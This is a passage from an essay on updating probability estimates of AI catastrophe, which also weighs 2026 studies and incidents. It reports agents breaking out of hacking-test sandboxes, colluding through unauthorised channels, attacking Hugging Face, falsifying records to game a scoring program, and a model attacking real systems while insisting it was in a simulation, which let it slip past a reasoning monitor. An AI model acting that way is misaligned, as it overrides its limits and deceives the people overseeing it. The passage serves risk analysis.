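Suppose she had originally thought that APS systems were equally likely to come from language models or from some other method. She put the probability that alignment is difficult at 25% for language models and 55% for the other method, which averages to 40%. Now that she knows the systems will come from language models, she should use 25%, and the total falls from 9.9% to 6.2%. If she had thought language models were harder to align and swapped the two numbers, the total would rise to 13.6%.

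The date also matters, because if APS systems arrive decades before 2070, people have had less time to prepare and more years remain before then in which something can go wrong. If she keeps alignment difficulty at 40% but raises high-impact failures to 75% and disempowerment to 50%, she gets about 14%. So the 10% follows only if the way the first two premises came true is no evidence about the others.

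### Changing a default with odds

A default has no separate steps to adjust, so the evidence has to act on the whole presumption. This is easiest with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and the rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that AI built with today's methods would dominate people, and then sees several years of mostly good behaviour from language models. If dangerous systems would behave this well only a third as often as safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and her odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. If dangerous systems would do so nine-tenths as often, the ratio is 0.9 and her odds fall only to 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

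How much good behaviour should weaken the presumption depends on how a person expects a dangerous system to act while it is still weak. In Cotra's story, Alex behaves well until it can win, so good behaviour hardly counts against the presumption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to misbehave early, as their paperclip-fetching robot does, so on their view good behaviour counts against it much more.

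Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, would lower an estimate of 80% to 58%. But if a dangerous model passes the first test because it can recognise tests, it will probably pass the other nine for the same reason, so those nine add almost no evidence.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. In one, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking Russia's president into using a nuclear weapon, and in the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, then sees three new weapons cause no nuclear strike, should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. The same arithmetic applies to a warning that each new AI model might be the one that causes a disaster. With the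 same starting numbers, three harmless releases would only slightly lower the probability that the risk is real, but fifty would lower it to about 27%.

### What would count against the presumption?

If a bad result would make someone more worried, a good result has to make her less worried, at least slightly. Suppose a test catches 10% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. Someone who thinks a system is 80% likely to be dangerous should expect an 8% chance that it fails, which would raise her estimate to 100%, and a 92% chance that it passes, which would lower her estimate to about 78%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average to the 80% she started with.

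In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018, roughly, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." (An a priori argument doesn't depend on observation.) The remark was offhand, but Carlsmith objects that evidence doesn't work that way.

The best protection against this is to say in advance what would change one's mind. Bensinger's premises make an exception for alignment breakthroughs, but two people could disagree about whether a result was a breakthrough. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, gave a more testable answer in an online discussion. He would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody could jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters for inputs or outputs. This is a good criterion because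 anyone can check it, and because it tests whether a model's good behaviour holds up when someone tries hard to break it, which he thinks matters.

Sceptics should make the same kind of commitment. Someone who expects dangerous systems to fail in small, correctable ways could say how large a failure, or how slow a correction, would make her doubt that expectation.

### Seeing it coming

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about people who become more worried each time a company releases a better model. Their reaction is reasonable if the improvement surprised them, but if they expected it, they should already have been that worried.

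A rational person can sometimes predict which way her estimate will move, though people often assume she can't. In Carlsmith's example, someone about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that Trump has won an election. She should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise to 100%. But she can't expect it to rise *on average*, because the 99% chance of a small rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall to zero.

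This limits how often large changes should happen. Someone who puts the risk at 10% shouldn't think there is a 60% chance that she will later put it at 20%, since those cases alone would bring the average of her later estimates to 12%. The chance that an estimate will ever double should be at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold should be at most 10%. With Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, the chance that he will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2% should be at most 0.01%. The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%.

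Carlsmith found that his own estimate failed a test of this kind. His 5% estimate included a 65% chance that APS systems would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing billions of machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

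This relies on trusting one's future reaction. Carlsmith grants that someone who fears flying shouldn't raise her current estimate of the chance of a crash just because she knows she will panic on board. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have much more information by then. He also thinks he had been imagining AI as unreal, much as a young man who signs up for a war may know that friends will die but not really expect it.

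Even so, some people with low estimates should expect to become more worried for a while. In an example that Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead. The passengers should therefore expect an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%. But if they raise it to 50%, they must have learned something besides the missing sign, or their first estimate was wrong.

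Advanced AI may be like this for someone who thinks that it will probably arrive and that people will probably survive it. Each year without a collapse in AI progress brings her closer to the danger she already expected, so her estimate should rise gradually, and better language models don't justify a sudden jump.

Carlsmith warns against applying these rules too strictly. People's estimates swing from day to day, partly because they can't keep all the evidence in mind at once. Someone who finds that her old estimate was badly wrong should say so and revise it, even if the change makes her earlier self look careless.

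### Understanding values and caring about them

Language models follow ordinary instructions much better than many people once expected AI to. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional picture of AI.

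In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that such stories described two problems. One was to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use, and the other was to make the machine pursue it. He thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to solving the first. It usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, though he doesn't claim that it cared about human values. He concludes that people at MIRI, who had said both problems were hard, should now think that alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought.

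Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was always making it care. If he is right, a model is equally likely to understand human values whether alignment is easy or hard. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so evidence that models understand human values should not change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is.

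But GPT-4 wasn't a superintelligence, and another participant answered that everyone agrees a superintelligence would understand people, and that the disagreement is about what happens before then. Barnett quotes MIRI's side admitting that its researchers hadn't expected AI to use language so well so soon, before it could match humans at general science. Suppose such early understanding had a 50% chance if alignment is manageable and a 30% chance if it is very hard. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, so someone who starts 80% sure that alignment is very hard should drop to about 71%.

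How much this helps depends on whether anyone can use the understanding. Bensinger asked for a concrete way that good language abilities would make it easier for people to control a superintelligence. One critic suggested that developers could make systems reason in ordinary sentences that people can read. A defender of MIRI's view compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Opponents replied that a stranger on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system that makes the decision.

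One commenter in the discussion challenged people who say that current models only predict what humans would approve of and have no preferences of their own. The commenter asked what these people have observed that they would be much less likely to observe if the models did have such preferences. This is a fair request for a likelihood ratio. Kovarik accepts that today's models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but he doubts whether this would last if developers made the models much more powerful and let them run for a long time.

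This evidence bears on Carlsmith's alignment premise and on the alignment survival story. It is a good reason to reject the idea that AI would do damage by misunderstanding its instructions, as a genie might. It also weakens the counting argument, because a system that learned human concepts from human writing didn't get its goals by random draw from all possible goals. But it doesn't show that a model that understands an instruction will follow it when breaking it would be useful.

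### Can AI repair AI?

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tests whether AI can help with that second problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave copies of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's own models, ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in other models. These included deception, power-seeking, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to choose what to try next.

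Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, if a model behaved well in 40% of test cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method closed 85% of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test that Claude had never seen, and the methods still helped with models up to 4.7 times larger.

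Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six of the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because only Claude could revise its ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues add that Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

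A second experiment is more relevant to the future, because a weaker model tried to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

These results count against high estimates for Carlsmith's alignment premise. They also support Bentham's Bulldog's third safeguard, that researchers will find better methods if ordinary training fails. It would have been alarming if visible bad behaviour had been hard to remove even from small models, so success in removing it should be mildly reassuring.

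This evidence is reassuring only about visible problems. Claude could improve a score because somebody had already built a test for the behaviour. A model that hides its aims would do well on that test both before and after the repair. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and that it didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

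A monitor found that the automated researchers also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because they still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so a weakness in that model could affect both the researchers and the monitor, as happens when safeguards share a cause of failure.

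### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models with reduced safeguards got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

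OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, separate running copies of its models, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

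Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to make the automatic scoring program pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. About 7% of the records that the investigators checked contained small-scale false entries, which agents had made while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.

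Fortune (2026) quotes a milder view from a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to rule people. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents identified the attack as out of bounds and unethical in their reasoning, and joined anyway.

In Carlsmith's chain, the incident bears first on alignment difficulty. The agents sought access to other people's systems because it would help with an unrelated task, which is a real example of instrumental convergence. But Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires agents to want enough power to disempower humanity, and nothing in the incident shows that any of them did. The incident also caused far less damage than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

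The incident is also evidence about oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop (2026) adds that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI blamed poor alignment as much as poor security. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that its product safeguards would have detected the attack. If so, the incident is better evidence about how the company ran its tests than about whether oversight can work. But companies will always have to study models before releasing them, and in Cotra's story about Alex the danger comes from inside the company.

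The attack also weakens Dung's neglected survival story, in which AI systems with different goals stop each other from taking control. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. These agents were copies of a few models working on similar tasks, so systems from rival companies might cooperate less. Still, developers can't assume that separate agents will restrain each other.

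In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The company had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. When the investigators replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but usually attacked anyway. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model behaved worse while treating a real situation as a test, which differs from the usual worry in AI testing that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real life.

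Some of the assessment is reassuring. Each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how they would have acted in a real one.

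The results for oversight were also mixed. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. That counts against the hope that developers can keep control by reading their systems' reasoning, at least if they rely on that alone.

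### How much should the incidents count?

Suppose someone thinks that incidents like these had a 30% chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an estimate of 5% rises to about 14%, and one of 80% to about 92%. If she would have expected such incidents equally in both cases, her estimate shouldn't change. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that it should barely change, because they expect badly behaved systems to fail early, while people can still correct them.

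She also shouldn't count the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as two independent pieces of evidence. All of them happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and both companies use similar training methods. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The incident would be weaker evidence about future systems if one faulty set of training tasks taught the agents to cheat than if the behaviour kept returning after developers removed such tasks. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

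In a chain, the same incident can raise the probability of some steps and lower that of others. A reader who has already set the first two premises to 100% might raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and high-impact failures from 65% to 75%. If she leaves disempowerment at 40%, her total goes from 9.9% to 17%. But she might also think that early scares will lead companies and governments to act, and lower disempowerment to 30%, which brings her total to 13%. Someone who starts from a default has to fit both effects into one likelihood ratio, and can easily consider only the effect that raises the risk.

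Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks there may not be many more such scares. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to get the answers to their tasks, but found hundreds working together. She had also never seen agents make such sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour. She now thinks that within six months, leading systems will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Later systems might help the group spread and weaken the security that would detect it.

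She writes that, compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is her sense of how far the behaviour has moved towards takeover, not the probability that takeover will happen, and the remaining distance could be much harder to cover. The agents weren't trying to fool human investigators or to survive after their task ended. She thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been, which is plausible, but the incident didn't test it.

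Her surprise gives her good reason to update, because she had studied these risks for years and still expected something much smaller. A reader who had already predicted that large groups of agents would cheat together has less reason to change their estimate, even if they find the details alarming.

### How stated estimates have moved

Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022. By his own rule, he should have thought such a doubling less than 50% likely when he published the first figure. He isn't sure he saw enough new evidence in those thirteen months to justify the increase, and thinks he may have been wrong before. The change came before ChatGPT, so the public excitement about language models can't explain it.

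The superforecasters' median estimate also rose, from 0.3% in the round that began in September 2022 to 1% in May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those dates, but months of discussion may have influenced the forecasters more than the new models did.

Thorstad, by contrast, became more sceptical. By 2023, when Carlsmith wrote about predictable updating, Thorstad considered his own estimate of one in five million "too generous". This is consistent, since a sceptic should usually expect to become more confident over time if he is right, but it leaves even less room for a future surprise.

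All of these changes came before the incidents of 2026. Cotra wrote about the Hugging Face attack within days of the investigators' report, and she clearly became more worried, but she didn't say how probable she thought catastrophe was before or after it. That makes it hard to tell how strong she thinks the evidence is, or to check later whether she raised her estimate too much.
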